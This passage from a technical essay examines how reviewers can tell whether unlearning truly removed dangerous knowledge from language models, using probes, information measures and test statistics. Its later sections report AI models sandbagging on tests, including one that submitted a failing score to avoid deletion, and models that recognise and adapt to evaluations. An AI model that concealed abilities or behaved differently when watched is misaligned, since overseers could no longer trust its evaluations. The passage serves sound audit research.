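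Ronchetti's results fit this analysis. One version of the method trains a small add-on to the weights by gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text. On Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced compliance with dangerous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless counterpart. But its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. By the definitions used here, the edit suppressed the ability. Ronchetti agrees that it mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts.

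The edit also seems to have worked by strengthening existing refusals, since SmolLM3-3B complied with nearly all dangerous requests both before and after it. Ronchetti also reports that the edited Qwen model resisted 100 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, but this is hard to interpret because the model had lost only about one point of accuracy before the fine-tuning.

Granite-4.2-3B lost much of its cybersecurity knowledge, with accuracy on those questions falling from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to chance. But its score on the general MMLU test also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. When Ronchetti protected enough directions to cover 99% of the harmless activations instead of 95%, MMLU recovered to 43.3%, but the cybersecurity score rose to 33.3%. None of the settings tested on the four models greatly reduced dangerous knowledge without also greatly reducing general knowledge. Such a setting may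 still exist, because the method edited only the attention output weights in the last quarter of each model's layers, and a more extensive edit might do better.

### From superposition to "removal cannot be certified"

Results like these can suggest that nobody could ever certify the removal of a dangerous ability. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Language models store more features than they have dimensions, so features share directions.
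2. Dangerous features share directions with useful ones that the developer must keep.
3. No edit can remove one of two overlapping features without harming the other.
4. A developer who must keep the useful abilities will therefore end up suppressing the dangerous one.
5. Nobody can tell suppression from removal.
6. So nobody can certify removal.

Language models plausibly store more features than they have dimensions, but this is unproven. Overlap could limit clean removal even if they don't, because features that occur together may share directions in a network with enough dimensions to separate them. The limit depends on dangerous features overlapping with useful ones, which is likely for dual-use subjects. The amount of overlap can change, however. Wybitul and colleagues reduced it by changing how they trained their models, and unlearning then did less damage.

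A linear edit can separate two overlapping features unless their directions lie on the same line. The edit stretches the representation, but the stretch is small at moderate overlap (a factor of 1.2 at $\rho = 0.5$) and becomes severe only as the directions converge. These limits apply only to linear edits of an otherwise fixed representation, and a developer can also retrain the representation.

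The definition of removal makes the standard even easier to meet. A reference model trained without virology would still contain knowledge of cell biology and whatever cell biology implies about viruses, so the developer only has to remove knowledge beyond that.

It is more plausible that developers will end up suppressing a capability, because suppression is the easiest way to satisfy a training objective that rewards bad performance on one subject and unchanged performance on everything else. Samanta and colleagues achieved it by changing one output's weights and bias, Kodama and colleagues found it after gradient ascent, and Ronchetti got it from a method designed to be precise. This tendency has exceptions, since B's signal shrank when the encoder was free to change, and distillation replaced the old encoding altogether. A model pretrained on filtered data may have as much superposition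 as any other, but the only virology to disentangle is what the filter missed.

It can be impossible to tell suppression from removal using a network's outputs alone. In the 16-feature network, AUROC for B was 0.499 after projection and 0.504 after suppression. The difference was easy to demonstrate with access to the weights, because restoring one bias brought B back in the suppressed networks.

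But this kind of test is much better at exposing suppression than at confirming removal. In the networks whose encoder had changed, neither restoring the bias nor using the linear probe revealed B, but the decision trees then found a signal. A reviewer who had stopped after two tests would have concluded that B had been removed. There is always another probe to try, so repeated failures to find a signal can make removal more credible but cannot prove it. This problem has little to do with superposition, since it would arise even if every feature had its own dimension.

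The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that overlap makes an ability easy to suppress and hard to remove, not that removal is impossible. If a developer has edited a trained model, kept its performance on neighbouring subjects, and offers only the model's outputs as evidence, a reviewer should presume that the ability is suppressed rather than removed until the developer shows otherwise.

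## What probes and other internal measurements can show

A reviewer who has a model's weights can look for a dangerous capability inside the network. Suppose a developer provides the weights and argues that the model can no longer answer virology questions, because answering them requires certain information inside the network and measurements that would detect that information found none. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The weakest premise is usually that the measurements would have detected the information.

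### Checking whether the weights changed

Some removal claims fail before anyone measures an activation. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as three parts: a step that modifies the input, the network itself, and a decoding rule that picks each token using the network's scores. Prompt-based unlearning changes only the input step, for example by adding instructions or corrupting questions about the forbidden subject. Decoding-based unlearning changes only the last step. In one version, the developer trains a second model to remember the forget set and subtracts a multiple of its scores from the original model's scores:

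$$\pi(x) - \kappa\,\tilde\pi(x)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the original network's list of scores, $\tilde\pi(x)$ is the second model's, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. The combined system stops giving the answers, but the original network computes the same scores as before. Hu and colleagues note that neither approach truly removes anything.

A reviewer can settle such a case in minutes by comparing the released weights with the original ones. If the files are identical, the developer has removed nothing. A difference does not show whether the developer removed the capability, because removal, suppression and routine fine-tuning all change the weights.

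### What a probe measures

When the weights have changed, the usual tool is a probe. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, has a typical design. For each question, the researchers prepare one text that ends in a correct answer and one that ends in an incorrect answer. They run both through the model and save the activations at the last token in every layer. For each layer, they then train a logistic regression to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones:

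$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\mathsf T}h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is correct, and training sets $w$ and $b$. The layer is chosen because the probe does best there on one set of questions, and the reported scores come from another set.

A logistic regression probe is linear because it relies on a single weighted sum of the activations. Suppose two activations have the same sign when an answer is correct and opposite signs when it is wrong, with all four combinations equally common. The best logistic regression gives both activations zero weight and does no better than chance, but a nonlinear probe that multiplies them is right every time.

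Nonlinear probes can detect knowledge that linear probes miss, but a powerful probe might also learn some virology from its own training examples. The reviewer would then credit the language model with the probe's knowledge. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes because their simplicity makes this mistake less likely, though it does not rule it out. A better safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on both the edited model and an otherwise identical model trained without virology. If the probe recovers correct answers only from the edited model, that model still holds the knowledge and the removal claim is false.

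One successful probe at one layer is enough to refute a claim that a capability was removed, but a failed probe is evidence only about the type of probe, the layers and the inputs that the reviewer tried. The type of probe can matter a great deal, as tests of RMU show. RMU drives activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless direction. It looked robust when Li and colleagues attached linear probes to the inner layers of edited models and scored them on multiple-choice questions. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead gave each layer its own copy of the model's output layer and trained the copy to write out answers from part of the forget set. When they tested these probes on the rest of the set, they found severe leakage after RMU. Their explanation is that a model can fail a multiple-choice question if an edit merely disturbs the ranking of a few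 tokens at one position.

In one example, a news article gave 2005 as the year of a party. A model edited with negative preference optimisation output 2004, but a probe a few layers from the end produced 2005. Such probes are large. A copy of the output layer in this seven-billion-parameter model has about 131 million weights, so it is especially important to compare the results with those from a model that never saw the articles.

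Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method in which these probes repeatedly learn to extract the answers while the model learns to defeat them. After this training, the probe's answer to the same question was nonsense. This may be a good way to remove information, but the probes used in training are a poor choice for the audit because the developer has optimised the model to defeat them. A reviewer should test the model with probes of a different kind.

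Even if an ability requires certain information, a probe's failure to find that information in the recorded activations does not show that the ability is gone. The model stores its knowledge in the weights, and each input brings only part of it into the activations. If a model acts ignorant unless a particular phrase appears in the prompt, it may never compute the answers during an audit that omits the phrase. Every probe could then fail even though the model still has the ability.

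### Zero mutual information

A more ambitious developer might claim that no probe of any kind could succeed. Let $S$ be a label, such as which of four answers is correct, and let $R$ be the activations at some layer, which researchers call a representation. The mutual information between them is the amount by which seeing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $S$, on average:

$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S\mid R)$$

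The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label $S$ before seeing the activations $R$, and $H(S\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely answers has two. A label is completely removed from a representation when the mutual information $I(S;R)=H(S)-H(S\mid R)$ is zero.

Mutual information is zero exactly when the label and the activations are independent, so that seeing particular activations $r$ does not change the probability of any label:

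$$P(S=s\mid R=r)=P(S=s)$$

A decoder is any procedure that predicts a label from the activations. If the activations $R$ are independent of the label $S$, a prediction of $s$ is correct with probability $P(S=s)$, the same as it would be without the activations. No decoder can therefore do better than always predicting the most common label, however much computing power it uses. The same limit applies to the network's own later layers, provided that $R$ includes the activations at every token they use.

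A little information permits only a small advantage. For a yes-or-no label with both values equally likely, Fano's inequality limits how low any decoder's error rate $p$ can be:

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\;\ge\;1-I(S;R)$$

With 0.41 bits of information, no decoder can be right more than about 86% of the time. The limit is about 67% with 0.08 bits and 53% with 0.002 bits.

This definition also shows why a network's failure to output an answer is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. At the last step, the network multiplies its final activations by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token, then converts the scores to probabilities. If moving the activations along some direction $v$ adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities do not change, because they depend only on differences between scores. The network could therefore encode the correct answer along $v$ without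 any effect on its output. Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. When $v$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of having this property, the information that reaches the output is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the signal along $v$, while the information in the hidden layer has a lower bound that does not depend on $W$. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, and the two bounds are not strictly comparable because only the output bound holds the prompt fixed.

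However, zero mutual information is the wrong target for knowledge of a subject. A model that never learned virology can still produce different activations for different virology questions. A decoder that contains virology knowledge could use those differences to identify each question and answer it. The mutual information between the activations and the correct answers can therefore be as high as possible even when the model lacks the knowledge, because the definition includes decoders that supply it.

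*Representation Unlearning* (2026) sets the even stricter target that activations carry no information about the forget-set inputs. A model that met this target could not tell one virology question from another, which a person with no training in virology can easily do. A more sensible test of a removal claim would limit the decoder's power and compare its score on the unlearned model with its score on a reference model.

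### Why samples cannot confirm zero

A finite sample also cannot confirm that mutual information is zero without further assumptions. For example, the signs of 40 activations in a network have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. If a coin toss had permanently assigned each combination a label of yes or no, the activations would determine the label completely.

If an auditor collects 10,000 examples and all combinations are equally likely, the chance that any two examples share a combination is only about 1 in 22,000. Without a repeat, the labels look like coin tosses unrelated to the activations. A network with no information would produce the same kind of data, so no statistical test could reliably distinguish that network from one that has the information.

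Trained networks are very unlikely to store facts this way, but that is an assumption the sample does not establish. The usual remedy is to limit the claim to a class of predictors. LEACE's guarantee covers linear predictors, and Samanta and colleagues point to kernel methods that cover richer classes.

Samples can be too small even for linear probes. Zephyr-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues tested RMU, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, while the whole WMDP benchmark has 3,668 questions. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so only its score on new questions is informative. If a reviewer holds out 400 yes-or-no examples, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a score of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy of nearly 55%.

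An upper limit on the mutual information would be the most useful number for an auditor who hopes to confirm removal. Probes provide lower limits, since they show only how much information at least one decoder can extract. *Representation Unlearning* describes minimising mutual information directly as intractable and minimises an upper limit instead. Calculating an upper limit requires knowing how the activations are distributed for each input, which is feasible if the developer adds noise of a known size.

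### An audit by information decomposition

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure in bits how much information remains after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to models fine-tuned on profiles of 200 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Their label $Y$ records whether a text belonged to the forget set. For each text, they compared the activations before unlearning, $B$, with the activations afterwards, $U$.

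Partial information decomposition divides what $B$ and $U$ together reveal about $Y$ into four parts: information found only in $B$, information found only in $U$, information found in both, and information that appears only when the two are combined. Goel and colleagues call the part found only in $B$ "unlearned knowledge" and the part found in both "residual knowledge". These two parts should add up to everything that the original model's activations reveal about the label:

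$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unlearned}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

To estimate the residual, they train one logistic regression on the last hidden layer of each model. Each regression predicts whether a text was in the forget set, with a penalty for disagreeing with the other. Whatever the two regressions can predict while agreeing counts as shared information. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality measures how closely the edited model resembles one retrained without the forget set, with 1 as a perfect match. The last column is the sum of the two amounts of information.

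| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Simplified version of the same | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | not reported | 0.002 | not reported |

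Every unlearning method left a much larger residual than retraining did. The retrained model's residual was almost zero, which shows that the measure falls when it should. Forget quality and the residual sometimes ranked methods differently. On a Gemma model, RMU had lower forget quality than negative preference optimisation (0.56 against 0.73) but a much smaller residual (0.07 bits against 0.23). The residual's correlations with the success rates of two known attacks on unlearned models ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership inference attack.

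The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. The sum in the last column describes the model before unlearning, so it should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. At least one sum must be wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which is larger than RMU's entire residual. The ranking of the five methods by residual was the same on all three model families that Goel and colleagues tested.

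Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are lower limits, and correctly argue that this suits an audit because a high residual is enough to fail a model. They also suggest that a residual near zero could certify a model, but a lower limit cannot support this because the true residual may be higher. For example, RMU's low score comes from logistic regression on one layer, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found leakage after RMU with a different kind of probe.

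Like a membership inference attack, the audit measures membership in the forget set rather than ability. Membership is a close proxy for ability when the forget set covers invented authors, because the facts about them appear nowhere else. Virology facts also appear in other texts, so the audit's result may not match what the model can do.

### Networks with a known code

These audits are difficult partly because nobody knows how the model encodes the information. Kodama and colleagues avoided this problem by applying an approach called combinatorial interpretability to small networks that recognise logical clauses. In these networks, "positive" neurons have large weights on the inputs that make up a clause and push the output towards yes, while "negative" neurons suppress false alarms. Because this encoding is visible in the weights, the researchers could see, without guessing whether a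 probe had missed something, that gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction had left the clause they were meant to erase almost intact.

They then trained the edited networks only on other clauses. In 83% of runs after task-vector subtraction and 46% after gradient ascent, the network again recognised at least 80% of the examples of the erased clause within 60 passes through the data. None of the distilled networks did. This training included no examples of the erased clause, so the networks that recovered must have relied on information still in their weights.

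Kodama and colleagues also compared the direction in which this training moved the weights with the direction of the task-vector edit. For the erased clauses, on average, at least 97% of the movement lay along the line of the edit. They interpret this as the network returning to its old code. However, the figure was nearly as high for clauses that nobody had tried to erase, so it may partly reflect a tendency of the weights for a clause to rise and fall together.

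In these networks, the developer is justified in assuming that the measurement would detect the information if it were present. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to larger models, and nobody has a comparable key to what a language model's weights encode.

### What sparse autoencoders can miss

The closest substitute for such a key is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations $a$ as a combination of entries from a long dictionary of directions:

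$$a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a dictionary entry, and $z_j$ is how strongly it is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the $z_j$ at zero. Researchers then label each entry based on the texts that activate it, such as "French text" or "viral proteins". A developer might search the dictionary of an edited model, find no entry for virology, and conclude that the model no longer represents the subject.

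But the dictionary may lack an entry for a feature that the model has, for example because the feature is rare. If a feature appears at one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the squared size of the activations there, leaving it out adds only about one ten-millionth to the relative reconstruction error, so training only weakly favors giving it an entry. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training on reconstruction alone also cannot reliably separate features that always appear together, unless additional assumptions are made.

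A dictionary can also divide a subject so finely that it has no entry for the subject itself. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate entries for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, even though the model may use punctuation as the feature. Knowledge of virology could similarly be spread over entries that look like protein names and laboratory equipment. Most sparse autoencoders also assume that concepts relate linearly to activations, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) points out, so they may miss anything encoded in another way.

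The dictionary's contents also depend on the training run. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. An activation generally has a unique sparse description only if the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as little overlap between its directions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn such dictionaries. Low overlap is least likely among features for closely related subjects, where removal is also hardest.

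A reviewer checking a removal claim already knows which concept to look for and can write labelled examples of it, so a probe is usually the more direct test. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to probe for, which is how Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend using them in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. For example, a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to viral genetics, in a model said to lack virology, would be a good reason to investigate further.

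### How far current tools can be trusted

Two of the leading interpretability teams no longer make fully explaining neural networks their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that it could address more directly. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the priorities of Anthropic's team had also shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make their outputs less informative and internal monitoring more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does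 not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model writes a description of some activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using this tool before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without saying so, and the researchers corroborated this with other methods. However, training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A mention of virology in a description is therefore worth checking, but its absence is little evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

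Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said much the same about using interpretability to look for misalignment. He was optimistic that it could demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

When probes find nothing, the result is more informative if the developer has also tested them on a model known to contain the knowledge. The original model is too easy a test because nobody has tried to hide anything in it. A harder test is a copy in which the developer has deliberately suppressed the knowledge and confirmed that it is still recoverable. If the probes miss the knowledge in that copy, their failure to find it in the released model is not evidence of removal.

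## What failed capability tests can show

Most removal claims rest on the edited model's poor score on a set of virology questions, which is simpler evidence than a probe provides. A high score would have been strong evidence of the ability, because a model can seldom answer hundreds of expert questions without knowing the subject. A low score is much weaker evidence of its absence, since the model might have done better with different questions, a better prompt or more time to reason. Researchers therefore treat a test score as a lower bound on ability, but the bound holds only after allowing for luck and cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union produced for outside evaluators, warns that models may search for the answers online or find solution files left in the test environment.

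A model may fail a virology test because it lacks the ability, because the test left out the questions on which it would have shown the ability, or because the testers asked suitable questions in a way that did not bring out what the model knows (weak elicitation). If the model still fails, asking more questions makes the second explanation less likely, and improving elicitation makes the third less likely. Neither step directly demonstrates that the ability is absent, which becomes the best explanation only once the other two are implausible.

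### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model completes a type of task with an unknown probability $p$, and testers make $n$ independent attempts that all fail. The chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty straight failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 10%, 300 with a rate of 1%, and 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%.

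A 1% success rate can still matter, because people can try more than once. Someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 300 has a 95% chance. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as with computer code that either works or doesn't, but a novice who gets 69 different answers to a virology question may not know which one is right.

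The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If testers try ten tasks 30 times each, and the model tends to either always pass or always fail a given task, the 300 attempts provide little more evidence than ten would. Ten failures are compatible with the model being able to do 26% of such tasks.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. A claim that a model has lost its virology knowledge is about the wider population, so the developer should report the larger uncertainty interval, the one for generalized accuracy.

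The agency's statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. This would help a reviewer interpret a small remaining score. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on open-ended virology tasks might have a small chance of succeeding at each task, or it might reliably complete one task in 20 and fail the rest. The second pattern would suggest that the edit missed a subtopic.

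### Scores close to chance

On a four-option test, a score has to be some way above the 25% expected from guessing before the difference means anything. One unlearned model scored 29.9% on about 1,270 questions before researchers fine-tuned it. The standard error, a measure of how much a guesser's score varies by luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1270}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The model was therefore about four standard errors above chance. A blind guesser would do this well only a few times in 100,000 tests, so "near chance" is a misleading description of the result.

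The source of the extra 4.9 points is less clear. If the model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, which gives a $k$ of about 6.5%, or 83 questions. But the extra points could also come from a weak tendency to choose the longest option. Comparison with a reference model could rule this out, but the standard error cannot.

With fewer questions, the same model would have appeared to lack the capability. On a 100-question test, it would probably get about 30 right, and a blind guesser does at least that well about 15% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant difference from chance", which means only that the data did not rule out guessing. Smaller tests make this result more likely, even when the model retains some of the capability.

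### Showing that two scores are close enough

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer names a margin $\Delta$ in advance and has to show that the edited model and the reference model differ by less than that. The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the edited model is better by $\Delta$ or more, and one against the possibility that it is worse by $\Delta$ or more. If $d$ is the observed difference and $\mathrm{SE}$ its standard error, passing both at the 5% level requires

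$$-\Delta < d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \Delta.$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin. The table shows this test for two models that both score around 30%, with the edited model scoring 1.5 points higher and a margin of five points.

| Questions per model | 90% interval for the difference (points) | Significant difference at the 5% level? | Equivalence shown? |
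|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.2 to 12.2 | No | No |
| 1,270 | −1.5 to 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.4 to 2.6 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 questions, the difference is not significant, but the edited model could easily be ten points better than the reference. With 10,000, the difference is significant and also too small to matter by the developer's own standard. (These intervals treat the two models' results as independent. Both models would normally answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question usually gives narrower intervals.)

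The upper limit is there to catch leftover ability, and the lower limit to catch a model that avoids answers it knows.

Showing that two models' scores are equivalent to within a margin as narrow as one point would take more than 11,000 questions per model, about three times as many as WMDP contains, even if the two scores came out identical. Someone also has to set the margin by deciding how much leftover ability is tolerable, which is a judgement about harm that can't be made by statistics. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, has evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect the full data, which makes it harder to adjust the margin afterwards.

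### Prompts that nobody sampled

These calculations all treat the test questions as a random sample from some population, and their conclusions apply only to that population. Three hundred failures on short English questions put an upper bound on the model's success rate on other short English questions, but not on questions in Portuguese, long conversations, or tasks where the model can use software tools.

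The gap can be large even when attackers and testers use the same kinds of prompt in different proportions. Let $p_{\text{test}}$ be the success rate on the testers' mix of prompts and $p_{\text{use}}$ the rate on the attackers' mix. If no kind of prompt is more than $c$ times as common among the attackers as among the testers, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le c\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

After 300 failures, the upper bound on $p_{\text{test}}$ is 1%. If $c$ is 100, the upper bound on $p_{\text{use}}$ is 100%, so the test establishes nothing about what attackers can do. If the attackers use a kind of prompt that the testers never sampled, no finite $c$ exists.

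Attackers also look for prompts that work and then keep using them. In the earlier example of a model that acts ignorant unless a particular phrase appears, suppose that one test prompt in a billion would contain the phrase. The success rate on the testers' population is below 1%, so the 3/n rule's bound is correct, but anyone who knows the phrase can still get an answer every time. Drawing more questions from the same population would help only if the testers could run billions of them.

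### Models that underperform

A model can also perform below its ability on a test. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model conceals its true ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that the model need not intend to do this. A bad actor could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. A well-meaning developer could produce the same result by accident, by using a shallow unlearning method that only suppresses the ability, and would sincerely believe that the ability had been removed.

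There is some evidence that models can deliberately underperform without special training. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models did worse on tests that appeared to measure safety than on those that appeared to measure capabilities. None of these cases concerned an ability that a developer claimed to have removed, but they make it harder to assume that a capable model is performing as well as it can.

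Larger samples are no remedy. They give a more precise estimate of how the model performs while it is underperforming.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, ran a blind trial to find out whether auditors could detect models that conceal ability. One team prepared five models. Two of them concealed ability on at least one test. The other three did not, though two of those had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team used the weights and the test results to try to work out which models were concealing ability.

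In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, and they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they considered fit to deploy was one of the two concealing ability. One of the honest models was a copy of a small model, padded with layers that did nothing to make it appear larger. The auditors found it suspicious because they expected better results from a model of its apparent size.

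Much of the auditors' difficulty came from prompting tests, in which they tried a range of prompts and looked for surprising improvements. Honest models often improved as much as the concealing ones or more, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. One concealing model improved less than two of the honest ones. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the auditors could not use a trusted model to establish what a normal improvement looked like.

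Probes gave better evidence. They correctly indicated deception in one of the concealing models across many tests. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a test task, which brought out the full performance of one concealing model. The other concealed its ability on only one task, and the auditors ran out of time to try the method on that task. An analysis after the game found that it would have worked, but that a demonstration from a different task did not bring out the concealed ability.

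Even so, the auditors' final judgments were correct in only two of five cases. The same training had raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by ten points, and they mistook this for a sign of concealment. The size of an improvement also did not reliably show how much ability a model had concealed. The model that concealed ability on one task improved by about 35 points, although it had been holding back only 13.

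The part of the study most relevant to removal claims may be its rule that the honest models could be no more than five points worse than the models they came from. Taylor and colleagues set this limit because they knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability. The trial therefore did not include a model that does badly because the ability is gone, which is the case a reviewer of removal claims most needs to recognise. The numbers are also too small to estimate error rates. One team had trained the concealing models specifically to fool the other, so a model that came to underperform by accident might be easier to catch.

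A single worked example contains very little virology, so if it raises a model's score across a whole virology test, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. But a modest gain is ambiguous, because the example may only have taught the model the test's format. Training on more material makes it harder to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning, the problem relearning tests try to solve.

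### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. According to IAPS, when the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the newer Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words, and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The International Network therefore advises evaluators not to infer from a model's silence that it is unaware of being tested.

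How much this changes a model's behaviour is a separate question, and cheema complains that Anthropic did little to estimate the size or direction of the effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured it for OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using tests of how agents respond to warnings and restrictions. All six models behaved *less* safely in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its behaviour substantially. The change went in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

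These experiments measured safe behaviour rather than knowledge, so they do not show that virology scores would shift in the same way. But the purpose of a virology exam is easy to guess, so a model that can adjust its answers to suit a test's purpose could do so here. A reviewer could ask the developer to run the same questions under several stated purposes, such as a safety audit, a university exam and a vaccine company's hiring test. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the lowest score would be poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Matching scores would remove only one reason for doubt, because a model that underperforms on virology in every setting would also produce them.

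### What a reviewer should see reported

Many misleadingly low scores probably occur because the testers made a mistake or didn't try very hard. The International Network lists several such mistakes: the company serving the model may have compressed it too heavily, the software may format conversations in a way the model was not trained on, or the model may refuse so subtly that an automatic grader counts the refusal as a wrong answer. Reading the transcripts of failed attempts will often reveal these problems. Testers can also use the same setup to test the model on subjects it should still know. If the model's scores on a subject such as vaccines are also well below the published ones, the setup may be at fault.

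The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. Elicitation techniques include prompts that break a task into steps, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, specify the type of analysis and run a pilot study, then fix egregious failures, try every prompting technique that might plausibly help, and report what did and didn't work. It describes elicitation as partly a craft and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a technique that failed on one model may still work on another.

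Trying many techniques can inflate the best score by chance. If testers try 50 prompts on the same 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses blindly will score about 35% with the luckiest prompt. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers explore by hand on a few questions, choose their prompts and settings using 70% to 80% of the total, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the final score. The smaller final set makes that score less precise. A score of 29.9% is four standard errors above chance on 1,270 questions, but only two on a quarter of them (about 318). The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a tester with a large set of questions can keep more of them for the final score.

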